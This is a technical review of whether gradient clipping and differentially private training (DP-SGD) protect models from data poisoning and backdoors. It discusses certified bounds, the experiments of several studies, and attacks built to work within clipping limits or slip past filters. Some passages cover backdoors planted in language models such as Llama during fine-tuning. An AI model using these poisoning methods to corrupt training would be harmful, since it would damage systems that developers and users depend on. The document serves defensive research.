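Under pure ε-privacy, the attacker can never bring a positive expected cost down to zero, but when δ is positive, the theorem's lower bound on that cost reaches zero after a finite number of changed records. Suppose the cost is 1 if the attack fails and 0 if it succeeds, and the attack always fails on clean data. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound stays positive for up to 12 changed records. From 13 onwards, the theorem no longer rules out an attack that always works.

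In practice δ makes little difference, because the pure guarantee is already negligible by the point where δ would matter. At 13 records, the pure guarantee ensures only that the attack fails about twice in a million runs. For the three records in the 1% example, δ = 10⁻⁵ raises the 20% limit by about 0.01 percentage points.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners directly. They used rules of thumb to choose which records to alter, then adjusted those records step by step to lower the attacker's expected loss. The attack succeeded when it could alter enough records, but it did less damage than the theorem allows. They suggest that privacy may protect better than the theory predicts, but a suboptimal attack would also explain the gap.

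Neither of the learners they attacked clips gradients. One adds a random term to the loss before training, and the other trains normally and adds noise to the finished model. The theorem covers any private learner, however it achieves privacy. DP-SGD, one such learner, needs clipping to limit each example's influence.

### Tracking every model an attacker could produce

The method of Sosnin and colleagues gives a guarantee without noise. It keeps a range of values for each parameter, wide enough to contain any value that an attacker could have caused by that point in training. In the notation used earlier, with clipping threshold C, learning rate η and k replaced examples in each batch of B, it works like this:

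1. Before training starts, the attacker has had no influence, so each range contains only the parameter's starting value.
2. For each clean example in the batch, calculate the lowest and highest gradient it could have, given that the parameters may lie anywhere in their current ranges.
3. Find the highest possible average gradient for each parameter. Assume that the attacker removed the k clean examples with the lowest gradients and inserted k poisoned ones with the highest value that clipping allows, which is C. The lowest possible average follows in the same way, with −C.
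4. Lower the bottom of each range by η times the highest average gradient, and move the top by η times the lowest one in the same manner. Then go on to the next batch.

The highest average gradient in the third step is

(1/B) · (sum of the B − k largest upper limits for clean examples + kC)

The term kC is the attacker's whole direct contribution, whatever the poisoned examples contain. Without clipping, this term would be infinite, and Sosnin and colleagues say they could not compute a guarantee. Clipping is optional against a weaker attacker who can only flip labels or change each feature by a small fixed amount, because the researchers can calculate how far such changes move a gradient.

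After training, the method calculates the lowest and highest score that each class could receive on a given test input from any model within the ranges. If the predicted class's lowest score is above the highest score of every other class, no permitted attack can change the prediction. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that pass this check and are classified correctly, so no permitted attack can reduce the model's test accuracy below it.

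This calculation resembles the step-by-step bound on the gap between a clean and a poisoned run. That bound used one constant, β, for how quickly gradients can change anywhere. The ranges replace β with figures calculated for the actual network and data, but errors still compound from step to step.

### Why the ranges grow too wide

A one-parameter model shows the problem. The loss on a data point a is again ½(θ − a)². All four points in the batch are 0, and the attacker may replace one of them at each step. Training starts at θ = 0 with C = 1 and η = 0.1.

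In the first step the clean gradients are all zero, so the average gradient lies between −1/4 and 1/4, and θ ends up between −0.025 and 0.025. The attacker can reach both ends of this range, so the bounds are exact. In the second step each clean gradient lies between −0.025 and 0.025. The method combines the lowest θ with the highest average gradient to get a lower bound of −0.0519. But these two extremes can't occur together, because the clean gradients are highest only when θ is highest. Once the attacker has pushed θ down to −0.025, the clean gradients push it back up, so the attacker can reach only −0.0481.

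At each step, the calculated range grows by 7.5% and then by another 0.025 in each direction, while the attacker's true reach shrinks by 7.5% and then grows by the same 0.025. After 20 steps, the calculated range is about −1.08 to 1.08, but the attacker can never push θ beyond 1/3 in either direction, because there the gradients of the three clean points cancel the clipped gradient of the poison.

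The bounds are also looser for networks with many parameters, because the method picks the k worst examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker has to use the same k examples for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that no practical attack could achieve this worst case for every parameter at once. They also note that the bounds tend to weaken exponentially with a network's depth, and that the guarantees are relatively weak for tasks with more than two classes. Useful results often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

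Their experiments reflect these limits:

| Data | Task | Batch size | Passes through the data | Seconds per step, ordinary training | Seconds per step, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity, 2,049,280 records | Predict consumption | 10,000 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | Identify the digit | 60,000 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| OCT-MNIST, 97,477 retinal scans | Tell normal from abnormal | 6,000 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
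| Udacity, 31,573 road images | Predict the steering angle | 10,000 | 2 | 42 | 53 |

Each MNIST batch held the entire dataset, so training took three steps. For the retinal scans and road images, they first trained a network on data they assumed was clean, then certified only the further training of its final, fully connected layers.

In their most informative experiment, Sosnin and colleagues trained a model on retinal scans with one disease left out, then added scans of that disease that an attacker might have tampered with, 3,000 per batch. If the attacker could only flip labels, certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 of the 3,000 labels were wrong. Below that number, training on the suspect scans was provably better than leaving them out. If the attacker could instead alter the images, by up to 0.02 per pixel, the limit was about 500 scans. The guarantee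 was weaker against an attacker who could insert arbitrary images and labels, which is the case that needs clipping. There, the clipping thresholds that raised certified accuracy lowered the model's accuracy when there was no attack.

These numbers are far larger than the handful of records the privacy bound can cover, but they apply to a few large training steps on part of a small network. Protection against backdoors was much weaker. Even without poisoning, allowing an attacker to change each pixel of a test image by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy to below 50%.

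On MNIST, they compared their guarantee with Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, so one poisoned example can affect only one vote. With 3,000 models, the voting method did at least as well for every number of flipped labels. It needs no gradient clipping, but an operator has to train and store 3,000 models and have enough data to divide among them.

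Sosnin and colleagues also ran simple attacks to see how much of the calculated range an attacker could reach. On the electricity data, the poisoned runs stayed close to the clean run, while the ranges spread much wider. The comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from loose bounds and how much from weak attacks.

### Tighter certificates and their cost

Later work has tried to close that gap. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gets tighter ranges by replacing the simple range calculations with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. The paper also uses the method to certify privacy and the removal of individual records from a trained model.

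They list noise and clipping among the defences that "may not generalize" to new attacks, and cite Hong and colleagues, who call the same technique attack-agnostic. The disagreement is about evidence. Limiting each gradient doesn't guarantee anything about the finished model until someone works out the limit's effect over the whole of training.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, wrote the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Solving it exactly finds the most damaging attack possible and proves that no other attack does more damage. They did this in experiments on small linear models, and the proof holds only for one fixed set of starting values and one fixed order of the data. They kept the problem finite by limiting the feature values of inserted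 examples, so clipping gradients is not the only way to make a proof possible.

Exact answers will probably remain slow to compute. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can change only labels and wants one test point misclassified. They proved that finding a model's exact robustness to this attack is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known method stays fast on every large dataset. They instead calculated upper and lower limits on the robustness, and reported that this was efficient on many public datasets.

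### Privacy without clipping

The privacy bound requires noise, but the range calculation needs only clipping. Neither proof shows whether clipping or noise is responsible when DP-SGD stops an attack in an experiment.

Oprea and Jagielski tested privacy without clipping by using objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the loss of a logistic regression model and then minimises the result. As ε grows, the random term shrinks and the method becomes ordinary training, so any difference between the two comes from the privacy mechanism. They attacked 100 test points, one at a time, by replacing five training records with mislabelled copies of the target. They measured vulnerability on the same scale as in their clipping experiment, from 0 for a complete defence to 1 for no benefit.

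| Data | ε | Accuracy | Median vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points in two dimensions | 2 | 97.5% | 1.16 |
| Synthetic points in two dimensions | 1 | 95.7% | 2.00 |
| Synthetic points in two dimensions | 0.5 | 92.0% | 4.32 |
| Handwritten 3s and 5s | 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 |
| Handwritten 3s and 5s | 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 |
| Handwritten 3s and 5s | 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 |

Stricter privacy made the models more vulnerable on both datasets. In every row, at least three quarters of the targets scored above 1, which is worse than with no defence. By contrast, clipping without noise had a median score of 0.24 at its best threshold.

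Private training also harmed predictions that nobody had attacked, an effect Oprea and Jagielski call "friendly fire". For a typical digit, the chance that private training raised the loss by more than 0.1 was 19% at ε = 2 and 37% at ε = 0.5. With clipping alone, the median chance was at most 3%, even though they counted any increase above 0.01. The digits that were easiest to poison also tended to be ones that private models got wrong without an attack (the correlation between poisoning damage and private accuracy was −0.83).

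These results don't contradict the theorem of Ma and colleagues, because the two use different baselines. For example, suppose an ordinary model's loss on an image is 0.01 when trained on clean data and 0.02 when trained on poisoned data, while a private model's losses on the same image are 0.100 and 0.105. The attack raises the private model's loss by only 5%, well within the theorem's limit. Oprea and Jagielski's scale measures from the ordinary model's clean loss, so the private model's vulnerability is (0.105 − 0.01)/(0.02 − 0.01) = 9.5, nearly all of it caused by the noise.

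The right baseline depends on the decision. An operator who has to use differential privacy anyway, perhaps because of regulation, can use the theorem to estimate how much poisoning the model will tolerate. If the operator is considering privacy only as a defence, the relevant comparison is with ordinary training, and private training did badly in that comparison. The experiment covers only logistic regression, however. Oprea and Jagielski point to work in which private training helped much larger models resist backdoors, and say that the difference still needs an explanation.

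### Adding noise to clipped gradients

Hong and colleagues first found a good clipping threshold and then added noise. Against random label flipping, with a threshold of C = 4 and noise multipliers σ from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1, the relative accuracy drop was larger than with clipping alone. Noise also did not help against the stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which clipping alone had failed to stop.

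The results for single poisoned examples are harder to interpret:

| Data | Clipping alone | Attack success | Clipping and noise | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | C = 0.1 | 9.33% | C = 4, σ = 0.01 | 8.97% |
| FashionMNIST | C = 1 | 1.33% | C = 2, σ = 0.8 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | C = 0.1 | 21.00% | C = 0.1, σ = 0.4 | 21.21% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that noise reduces the success rate further. But the threshold also differs between the two columns for FashionMNIST and Purchase-100, and the improvements are small, at 1.33 percentage points and less than half a point respectively. Only the CIFAR-10 comparison keeps the threshold fixed, and there noise left attack success essentially unchanged.

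Adding noise did, however, reduce the relative accuracy drop from 0.48 to 0.15. This is surprising because noise normally lowers accuracy. The noise may have helped the optimiser escape a poor solution caused by such a low threshold, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. These sweeps suggest that clipping provided most of the protection and that noise sometimes made a given threshold more usable.

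### Four private methods against backdoors

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) viewed noise more favourably in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*. They planted backdoors in MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adding a small patch to half the training images in one class and labelling them as another class. Without a defence, the CIFAR-10 model had 91.24% accuracy on clean images, and the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time.

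With DP-SGD's clipping threshold fixed at 1.2, adding more noise lowered the attack's success. It also lowered clean accuracy, by an amount that depended on the optimiser. Noise can therefore weaken a backdoor in a model that already clips its gradients, but this may only be because the model learns less from all of its data, and so learns less about the patch.

Changing the threshold at a fixed noise multiplier had no consistent effect. With one optimiser and a low learning rate, a small threshold lowered accuracy but left the backdoor strong. Razmi and colleagues suspect that the resulting model could barely learn ordinary images but still picked up the patch, which looks the same every time.

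Razmi and colleagues compared DP-SGD with three methods that achieve privacy without gradient clipping. In PATE, many "teacher" models train on separate parts of the data and vote on labels for a "student" model, and noise in the vote count provides the privacy. ALIBI and LP-2ST protect only the labels. ALIBI adds noise to them and then estimates the originals during training, while LP-2ST randomly replaces some of them. In one test on CIFAR-10, the researchers put the patch on 10% of the images in the attacked class and looked for the weakest privacy setting that kept attack success at or below 1%.

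| Method | Accuracy | ε | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 88.67% | 2 | 140 s |
| PATE | 85.02% | No limit | 220 s |
| ALIBI | 89.53% | 2 | 59 s |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9 | 58 s |

(The values of ε for ALIBI and LP-2ST cover only the labels, so they are not comparable with the other two.)

PATE met the target with no noise, and therefore no privacy guarantee. Across the CIFAR-10 experiments with the stronger attack, the noise-free version also gave the best combination of high accuracy and low attack success. Razmi and colleagues attribute this to the separate teachers and to a rule that discards an image unless enough teachers agree on its label. Protection therefore doesn't require a formal privacy guarantee. ALIBI's result suggests that it doesn't require clipping either, since noise in the labels can break the link between a patch and the attacker's chosen class.

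The comparison shows that several mechanisms can weaken a backdoor, but it doesn't establish what happens within DP-SGD. Xu and colleagues had already found that clipping alone can weaken backdoors in text classifiers. Noise may add to that effect, replace it, or just make the model worse at everything.

### Why data theft is different

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a privacy attack by a client that follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct the other clients' text. Every client sees the shared model before and after an update, so it can calculate the combined gradient and subtract its own part. The attacking client then generates candidate sentences, checks whether each one's gradient is present in what remains, removes the confirmed ones and searches again.

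One experiment tested clipping and Gaussian noise as defences on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with four clients holding 32 film-review sentences each. Without a defence, the attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word. It still recovered 100 with clipping, but none when Gaussian noise was added to the shared gradient, at every noise level tested.

This result is unsurprising, because clipping does not change a gradient's direction, which carries the information about the words. The attack already estimates how much each sentence's gradient contributes to the total, so rescaling does not hinder it. Noise changes every entry of the gradient, so the attack's check on candidate sentences fails.

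A poisoner wants to change the model rather than steal data. To do this, a poisoned gradient has to be large enough to compete with the clean ones, and clipping limits its size. We can therefore infer little about whether a defence stops poisoning from evidence that it stops data theft, even though DP-SGD is the standard tool against data theft and a candidate for use against poisoning.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

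Researchers could find out which part of DP-SGD protects against poisoning by training the same model on the same poisoned data with neither clipping nor noise, with clipping only, with noise only, and with both. Xu and colleagues came closest to this when they tested clipping and noise separately and together, and in one case the combination worked far better than either alone. The effects may therefore not simply add up, and a study that omits one of the four versions could miss this.

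The proposed experiment would have to keep the absolute amount of noise the same. DP-SGD adds noise with standard deviation σC, so lowering the threshold C at a fixed multiplier σ also lowers the noise. The threshold sweep by Razmi and colleagues changed the threshold and the noise at once. The noise-only version of the proposed experiment would add noise with the same standard deviation σC to unclipped gradients. This would not guarantee privacy, but it would isolate the effect of noise on the attack.

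Each version would also need a counterpart trained the same way on clean data. Comparing the two would show how much damage the attack does, and comparing the clean counterpart with an ordinary model would show how much damage the defence does by itself. These comparisons would resolve the dispute over baselines between Ma and colleagues on one side and Oprea and Jagielski on the other.

A further control would test whether the defended model resists poison only because it has learned little. Researchers could stop ordinary training early, when its clean accuracy matches that of the defended model. If the attack fails just as often against this early-stopped model, neither clipping nor noise explains the resistance. If clipping alone resists the attack better than this control and as well as full DP-SGD, an operator with no need for privacy could leave out the noise and avoid the accuracy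 loss it causes.

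## The case that attackers can work within the limit

Clipping caps the length of a gradient but doesn't change its direction. Sceptics argue that an attacker who contributes to a pooled dataset can still do damage under that cap, because the damage also depends on the direction of the poisoned gradients and how consistent that direction is. If the poisoned gradients aren't longer than the clean ones, clipping won't shrink them any more than it shrinks the clean ones.

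A low threshold could help the attacker. Suppose a batch has 99 clean gradients of length 2 and one poisoned gradient of length 0.5, all pointing the same way. Clipping at a threshold of C = 1 halves the clean gradients and leaves the poisoned one unchanged, so the poisoned gradient's share of the step doubles from 0.25% to 0.5%.

### Are poisoned gradients longer?

The general case for clipping assumes that poisoned gradients are longer than clean ones, but the evidence for this is mixed for backdoors. Hong and colleagues found that the difference in length faded as their model learned the white-square backdoor. By the end of re-training, the ratio of poisoned to clean gradient length was moving towards zero, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the poisoned gradients were shorter.

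Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found that models learn backdoors quickly. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks in turn and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images during standard training. The loss fell much faster on the poisoned images in all nine cases, and for six of the attacks the loss on those images was almost zero after two passes through the data. It fell faster for stronger attacks.

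A low loss implies a small gradient. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the image's label, the gradient with respect to that label's score has size 1 − p, or 1 − e^(−L) at a loss of L. That is 0.02 for a loss of 0.02 and 0.63 for a loss of 1. A clean image that is still hard for the model to classify can therefore produce a score gradient about 30 times as large as that of a backdoored image the model has already learned.

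This evidence is indirect, because Li and colleagues measured loss, not the length of the full gradient. Some poisoned images also kept a high loss even when the average was low. Clipping could also act during those first passes, when the poisoned examples have most of their effect, and by slowing the learning it would probably keep their gradients large for longer. But the finding does suggest looking for poison among the examples with the lowest loss, which clipping leaves at full weight. The defence that Li and colleagues built isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss early in training, then trains the model to unlearn them.

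Recent work on language models has found a signature that doesn't depend on length at all. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, computed a gradient for each fine-tuning example at the output layer of Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Such a gradient is a matrix, which one can split into separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Writing s₁ to s₁₆ for the 16 largest strengths, they calculated

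pⱼ = sⱼ/(s₁ + … + s₁₆), score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆)/log 16

The score is 0 if one pattern accounts for the whole gradient, 0.25 if two patterns share it equally, and 1 if all 16 do. Poisoned examples scored higher than clean ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to learn the trigger from a poisoned example while preserving its normal behaviour, which spreads the example's gradient over more patterns.

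They filtered out the high-scoring examples before fine-tuning, in 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four backdoor attacks. The filter removed every poisoned example and reduced the attack success rate from between 50% and 99.5% to zero. It was less precise on WebQA, where more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean.

Clipping multiplies every singular value by the same factor, so it doesn't change this score. A defender who relies on this signature needs a filter instead. The result supports one part of Hong and colleagues' premise, that poisoned gradients differ from clean ones. It doesn't show whether poisoned gradients are also longer, because the score doesn't depend on length.

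### Thousands of copies of one image

Hong and colleagues themselves reported the clearest measured failure of clipping on pooled data. They tested an indiscriminate attack by Steinhardt and colleagues on the linear classifier that separates dresses from coats, using 40 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. Without clipping, the relative accuracy drop was 0.178. Thresholds between 4 and 8 brought no improvement, and clipping at C = 2 made the attack more damaging, increasing the drop to 0.217.

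Hong and colleagues traced the failure to the poison's lack of variety. Of the 4,320 poisoned images, 3,970 showed the same coat and the other 350 showed two kinds of dress. The model first found a boundary that separated these few points, then adjusted it to fit the clean images. By contrast, flipping labels at random produces poison as varied as the clean data, and the model could still learn its boundary from the clean majority.

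Hong and colleagues also found that clipping at C = 4 raised the average ratio of poisoned to clean gradient length from 2.5 to 3.6, when the defence should lower it. A likely reason is that the poison consisted of copies of one image. The study compared average gradients, and varied clean gradients partly cancel when averaged. Two gradients of length 1 at right angles, for example, have an average of length 0.71. Identical gradients don't cancel, and clipping each copy doesn't change that. Hong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the poison had less influence on the clipped model, which is hard to reconcile with the higher ratio.

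They respond to the failure by calling the attack "unrealistic". An operator who looked at the data would notice thousands of identical coats, and a simple check for duplicates would remove most of them. The attack also exploits a weakness of linear models. This response is reasonable for an operator who runs such checks, but a defence that needs them is no longer attack-agnostic.

### A backdoor designed for clipping

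Ordinary backdoors rely on large errors to produce long gradients, so clipping weakens them. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* introduces a backdoor that relies on the gradients' direction instead. The attack places the poison along the direction in which the clean data vary least.

This works because clean gradients can largely cancel while poisoned ones add up. Suppose each batch has 99 clean gradients whose components along some direction are about 0.01, with random signs. Over 100 steps, their sum is typically about 1. If each batch also has one poisoned gradient of length 1 that always points in this direction, which clipping at C = 1 leaves unchanged, the poisoned gradients add up to 100. If the clean components were about 0.5 instead, their sum would typically be about 50, and the same poison would be much harder to distinguish from chance.

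The researchers wanted to measure how much privacy DP-SGD really provides, so they scored the attack by how reliably it left a detectable mark. For each setting, they trained 500 models with the poison and 500 without, and tested each model for the backdoor. They then calculated the smallest privacy budget ε consistent with the test's success rate. The experiment could produce a value of at most 4.54, and only if a single poisoned record was enough to leave the mark and the test never made a mistake.

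Without added noise, an ordinary backdoor reached at most 0.11 on FashionMNIST pictures of T-shirts and trousers. The table shows the new backdoor's results on small neural networks, also without noise, so clipping was the only defence. The spread refers to the random values from which training starts.

| Data | Spread of starting values | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | None | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
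| FashionMNIST | Half the standard | 0.29 | 0.95 | 2.36 |
| FashionMNIST | Standard | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Purchase-100 | Half the standard | 2.73 | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| Purchase-100 | Standard | 1.52 | 3.08 | 4.52 |

With fixed starting values, the test always detected the effect of one poisoned record among 6,000, at every threshold. Random starting values made this effect harder to detect, probably because the clean data hardly move the parameters in the poisoned record's direction, so each model keeps much of its starting value in that direction. Random starting values made less difference on Purchase-100, where training ran longer and at a higher learning rate.

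The experiment shows that a single record can still do harm when gradients are clipped at these thresholds. But except when the starting values were fixed, a lower threshold almost always weakened the attack, and the result depended more on the threshold than on the amount of noise. On FashionMNIST, training accuracy stayed between 96% and 98% throughout, so lowering the threshold barely affected it.

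A poisoned input can also leave a detectable mark on a model without doing harm. The test measures the model's output on the poisoned input itself, not its mistakes on ordinary pictures. The attacker needs the training data to find the right direction, and an input placed in that direction probably doesn't look like clothing. The researchers themselves ask how realistic such cases are.

### Preparing a model for a harmful step

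Clipping limits how far one step moves the parameters, but the same small movement can do very different amounts of damage to different models. Let v be the gradient of the loss on held-out test data. A step with gradient g and learning rate η changes that loss by approximately

−η · ‖v‖ · ‖g‖ · cos(angle between v and g)

Clipping keeps ‖g‖ at or below C, but it does not limit ‖v‖ or the angle between g and v, both of which depend on the model's current state.

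Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, attacked models that keep training as new data arrive. Their attacker spends many steps moving the model into a state where one particular batch, which can itself be entirely clean, will do great damage. Test accuracy stays roughly normal during these steps, so an operator who monitors it sees no reason to intervene.

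They tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 1,000 preparatory steps. With clipping at C = 10, accuracy fell from 82.1% just before the final batch to 27.7% one step later. The table compares accuracy after the final step for this attack and for one that skips the preparation and sends a single poisoned batch, scaled up by the largest factor they tried.

| Attack | No clipping | C = 10 | C = 1 | C = 0.1 |
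|---|---|---|---|---|
| One poisoned batch | 10.2% | 72.1% | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| Preparation, moderate setting | 21.7% | 27.7% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| Preparation, strongest setting | 11.2% | 21.2% | 61.9% | 76.6% |

Clipping at C = 1 made the single poisoned batch harmless but not the prepared attack. At C = 0.1 it blunted both.

However, these figures are for clipping *after* aggregation, as in batch clipping. In the experiment, each of the 100 examples in a batch stood for a separate participant, and the attacker set one participant's gradient directly. An attacker who can do this can control the direction of the whole step by subtracting everyone else's gradients from the total they want and sending the difference, however large it is. Clipping then shortens the total but doesn't change its direction.

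Pang and colleagues show that clipping *before* aggregation prevents this trick, because it cuts the difference to length C like any other contribution. The accuracies in the table don't apply to this case, so the experiment is strong evidence against batch clipping but only suggestive about per-example clipping.

An attacker who could only alter images did less damage. In a test where the attacker made faint changes to every image during the preparation, the final step lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.1%. Both versions of the attack assume that the attacker can read the model's current parameters and respond to them during training. Someone who contributes to a fixed dataset, which the operator later shuffles, can't do that.

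### Turning malicious gradients into images

A contributor to a dataset can't normally set a gradient directly, and defenders have seen this as some protection. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the number of parameters in a typical network, so most conceivable gradients don't correspond to any image. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) tested how much protection this gives in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. They started from a malicious gradient and searched for valid images that would produce a gradient close to it, with a technique that privacy attackers use to reconstruct training data.

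In ordinary SGD training of a convolutional network, poisoned images making up 1% of each batch caused three out of four training runs to diverge. The attack builds its malicious gradients by taking the average clean gradient and shifting each entry by a multiple of that entry's normal variation.

Bouaziz and colleagues used plain SGD, the optimiser Adam, and SGD with a filter called Multi-Krum. They did not use gradient clipping, so we can only infer how it would have performed, and the inference differs between their experiments. When training simply averages the gradients, an attacker who controls 1% of the batch gains by making the poisoned gradients long. To reverse the direction of the average, they have to be more than 99 times as long as the average clean gradient. Per-example clipping is well suited to limiting the influence of such long gradients.

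The result with Multi-Krum is more worrying for defenders. This filter keeps the gradients closest to their neighbours and discards the rest, so it should reject a gradient that is much too long. With 5% poison, it still kept 91% of the poisoned gradients on average, and the attack severely damaged the model in some runs, although Multi-Krum made training more robust overall. It seems that images can produce harmful gradients similar enough to clean ones to pass the filter, and a clipping threshold that lets clean gradients through might not stop them either.

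Results with Adam also suggest that attackers may be able to work within the limit. Adam rescales the combined gradient, which prevents very large steps, much as batch clipping does. The attacks never made training with Adam collapse, but they did slow it down. With 20% poison, one attack delayed the network's best validation accuracy from the 4th pass through the data to the 34th, and lowered it from 67.1% to 61.2%.

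The attacker in these experiments knows the model's parameters at every step and adds fresh poison each time. Bouaziz and colleagues call this impractical for now, but they allowed it to compare poisoned data fairly with directly written gradients. The attack also became weaker when they required the poisoned images to stay close to real ones.

### Poison that leaves no trace in curvature

An operator who doubts that clipping will stop an attack can fall back on inspecting the trained model for signs of poisoning. One such sign is the curvature of the loss with respect to the *input*, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the pixels change. Granziol (2026) proved in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that this sign can vanish while the attack keeps working.

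The proof concerns kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples and that Granziol uses as a model of very wide neural networks. The attacker inserts m copies of a poisoned example with label y, at a distance r from the input they want to control. The similarity between the two is k = e^(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If the poison dominates the model's behaviour near that input, it shifts the prediction by

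Δ = y · k · m/(c + m)

where c is the strength of the regularisation that keeps the model from fitting its data too closely. The main part of the curvature is

(r²/ℓ⁴) · Δ²

As r shrinks, k approaches 1 and the attack reaches full strength while the curvature falls to zero, a combination that does not occur in linear models. With m = c, y = 1 and ℓ = 1, moving the poison from r = 1 to r = 0.1 raises the shift from 0.30 to 0.50 and cuts the curvature from 0.092 to 0.0025.

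Granziol argues that training alone puts deep networks in this situation, because it pulls examples with the same label together in the network's internal representation. On CIFAR-10, a trigger moved images from every other class into a compact region near the clean images of the attacker's target class. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks began to succeed at poison levels too low for the trigger to show up in the curvature.

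None of this tests clipping, which acts on gradients with respect to the parameters, but we can work out those gradients in the same model. With a squared loss, an example's gradient has length |f(x) − y|, where f(x) is the current prediction. If training starts from a model that predicts 0 everywhere and all labels are +1 or −1, every gradient has length 1, whether the example is clean or poisoned, so clipping affects them all equally. If the poison is added later, when the model already predicts −1 at the poisoned input, a poisoned example labelled +1 has a gradient of length 2, while well-fitted clean examples have gradients near 0. The same poison can therefore satisfy the large-gradient premise in re-training but not in training from scratch.

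Granziol's own defence penalises the model for being sensitive to small changes in its inputs. It made the attacks less effective, especially when combined with random cropping and flipping of the training images, but a stronger penalty always lowered test accuracy.

### An attacker who never sees the model

Defenders can fairly object that several of these attackers have unusual access, but this objection is weaker against the targeted attack in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020). The attacker makes nearly imperceptible changes to a small fraction of the training images and leaves their labels correct. The attack works on networks trained from scratch with new random starting values, so the attacker doesn't need to know the parameters of the victim's model. It was the first to cause targeted errors in modern networks trained from scratch on a poisoned version of ImageNet, a large collection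 of photographs.

The main method is to alter the poisoned images until their gradients point in the same direction as the gradient of the target image with the wrong label, so that training on either pushes the model the same way. Clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction, so it leaves this match intact.

An attack that matches gradient directions may still fail under clipping, because the poisoned gradients have to move the model far enough to change its prediction. Hong and colleagues found that clipping weakened another clean-label attack when the attacker had only one poisoned image. But an attacker who matches directions can spread the change across many images, and each image's gradient can then stay under the threshold.

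## How protection changes as the number of poisoned examples grows

Per-example clipping limits the length of each gradient, but gradients that point the same way still add up. In a batch of 100 examples clipped at C = 1, ten poisoned examples whose gradients have length 1 and the same direction produce a sum of length 10. If the 90 clean gradients also have length 1 but are at right angles to one another, their sum has a length of only √90, or about 9.5, so the poisoned examples move the model slightly further than the clean ones do.

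This example exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because real clean gradients point in similar directions to some extent. But an attacker can choose poisoned examples whose gradients align almost perfectly, and the bound on a poisoned batch's effect in one step grows in proportion to the number of these examples. The number needed to defeat a given clipping threshold has to be found by experiment.

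### From 6 poisoned sentences to 3,367

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, who developed *Amulet*, tested their film-review backdoor with four different numbers of poisoned sentences, including 67, at which DP-SGD almost neutralised the backdoor. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They put the trigger at a random position in each poisoned sentence, repeated every setting five times, and tested on 872 sentences.

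| Poisoned sentences | Share of data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01% | 17.4% | 2.4% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 3.6% | 94.2% | 2.0% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 1% | 99.95% | 54.7% | 94.1% | 50.2% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 5% | 100% | 97.3% | 93.8% | 98.6% | 88.1% |

DP-SGD stopped the backdoor almost completely at 67 poisoned sentences, about half the time at 673, and not at all at 3,367. Its accuracy was 1.4 to 2.0 points lower at ε = 8, and 5.4 to 7.6 points lower at ε = 1, than the 95.8% of an ordinary model trained on clean data. These losses hardly depended on whether the defence worked, so an operator watching clean accuracy would have had almost no sign that the backdoor had got through.

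Waheed and colleagues say this pattern follows the bound of Ma and colleagues, but that bound is too weak to explain the protection even at 67 sentences. Their other explanation fits better. They describe 67 poisoned sentences as a small set of outliers, and 3,367 as a subpopulation whose gradients point in the same direction, so limiting each sentence's influence doesn't stop the group. They didn't measure the gradients, so this remains a hypothesis.

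A privacy budget of ε = 1 requires more noise than ε = 8, yet at 673 poisoned sentences the extra noise lowered attack success by only 4.5 points, about the size of the standard error on each figure. At 3,367 poisoned sentences, it didn't lower attack success at all. It also reduced accuracy by four to six points. The small effect of the extra noise on attack success is what we would expect if clipping provided most of the protection, but the study didn't test clipping without noise to confirm this.

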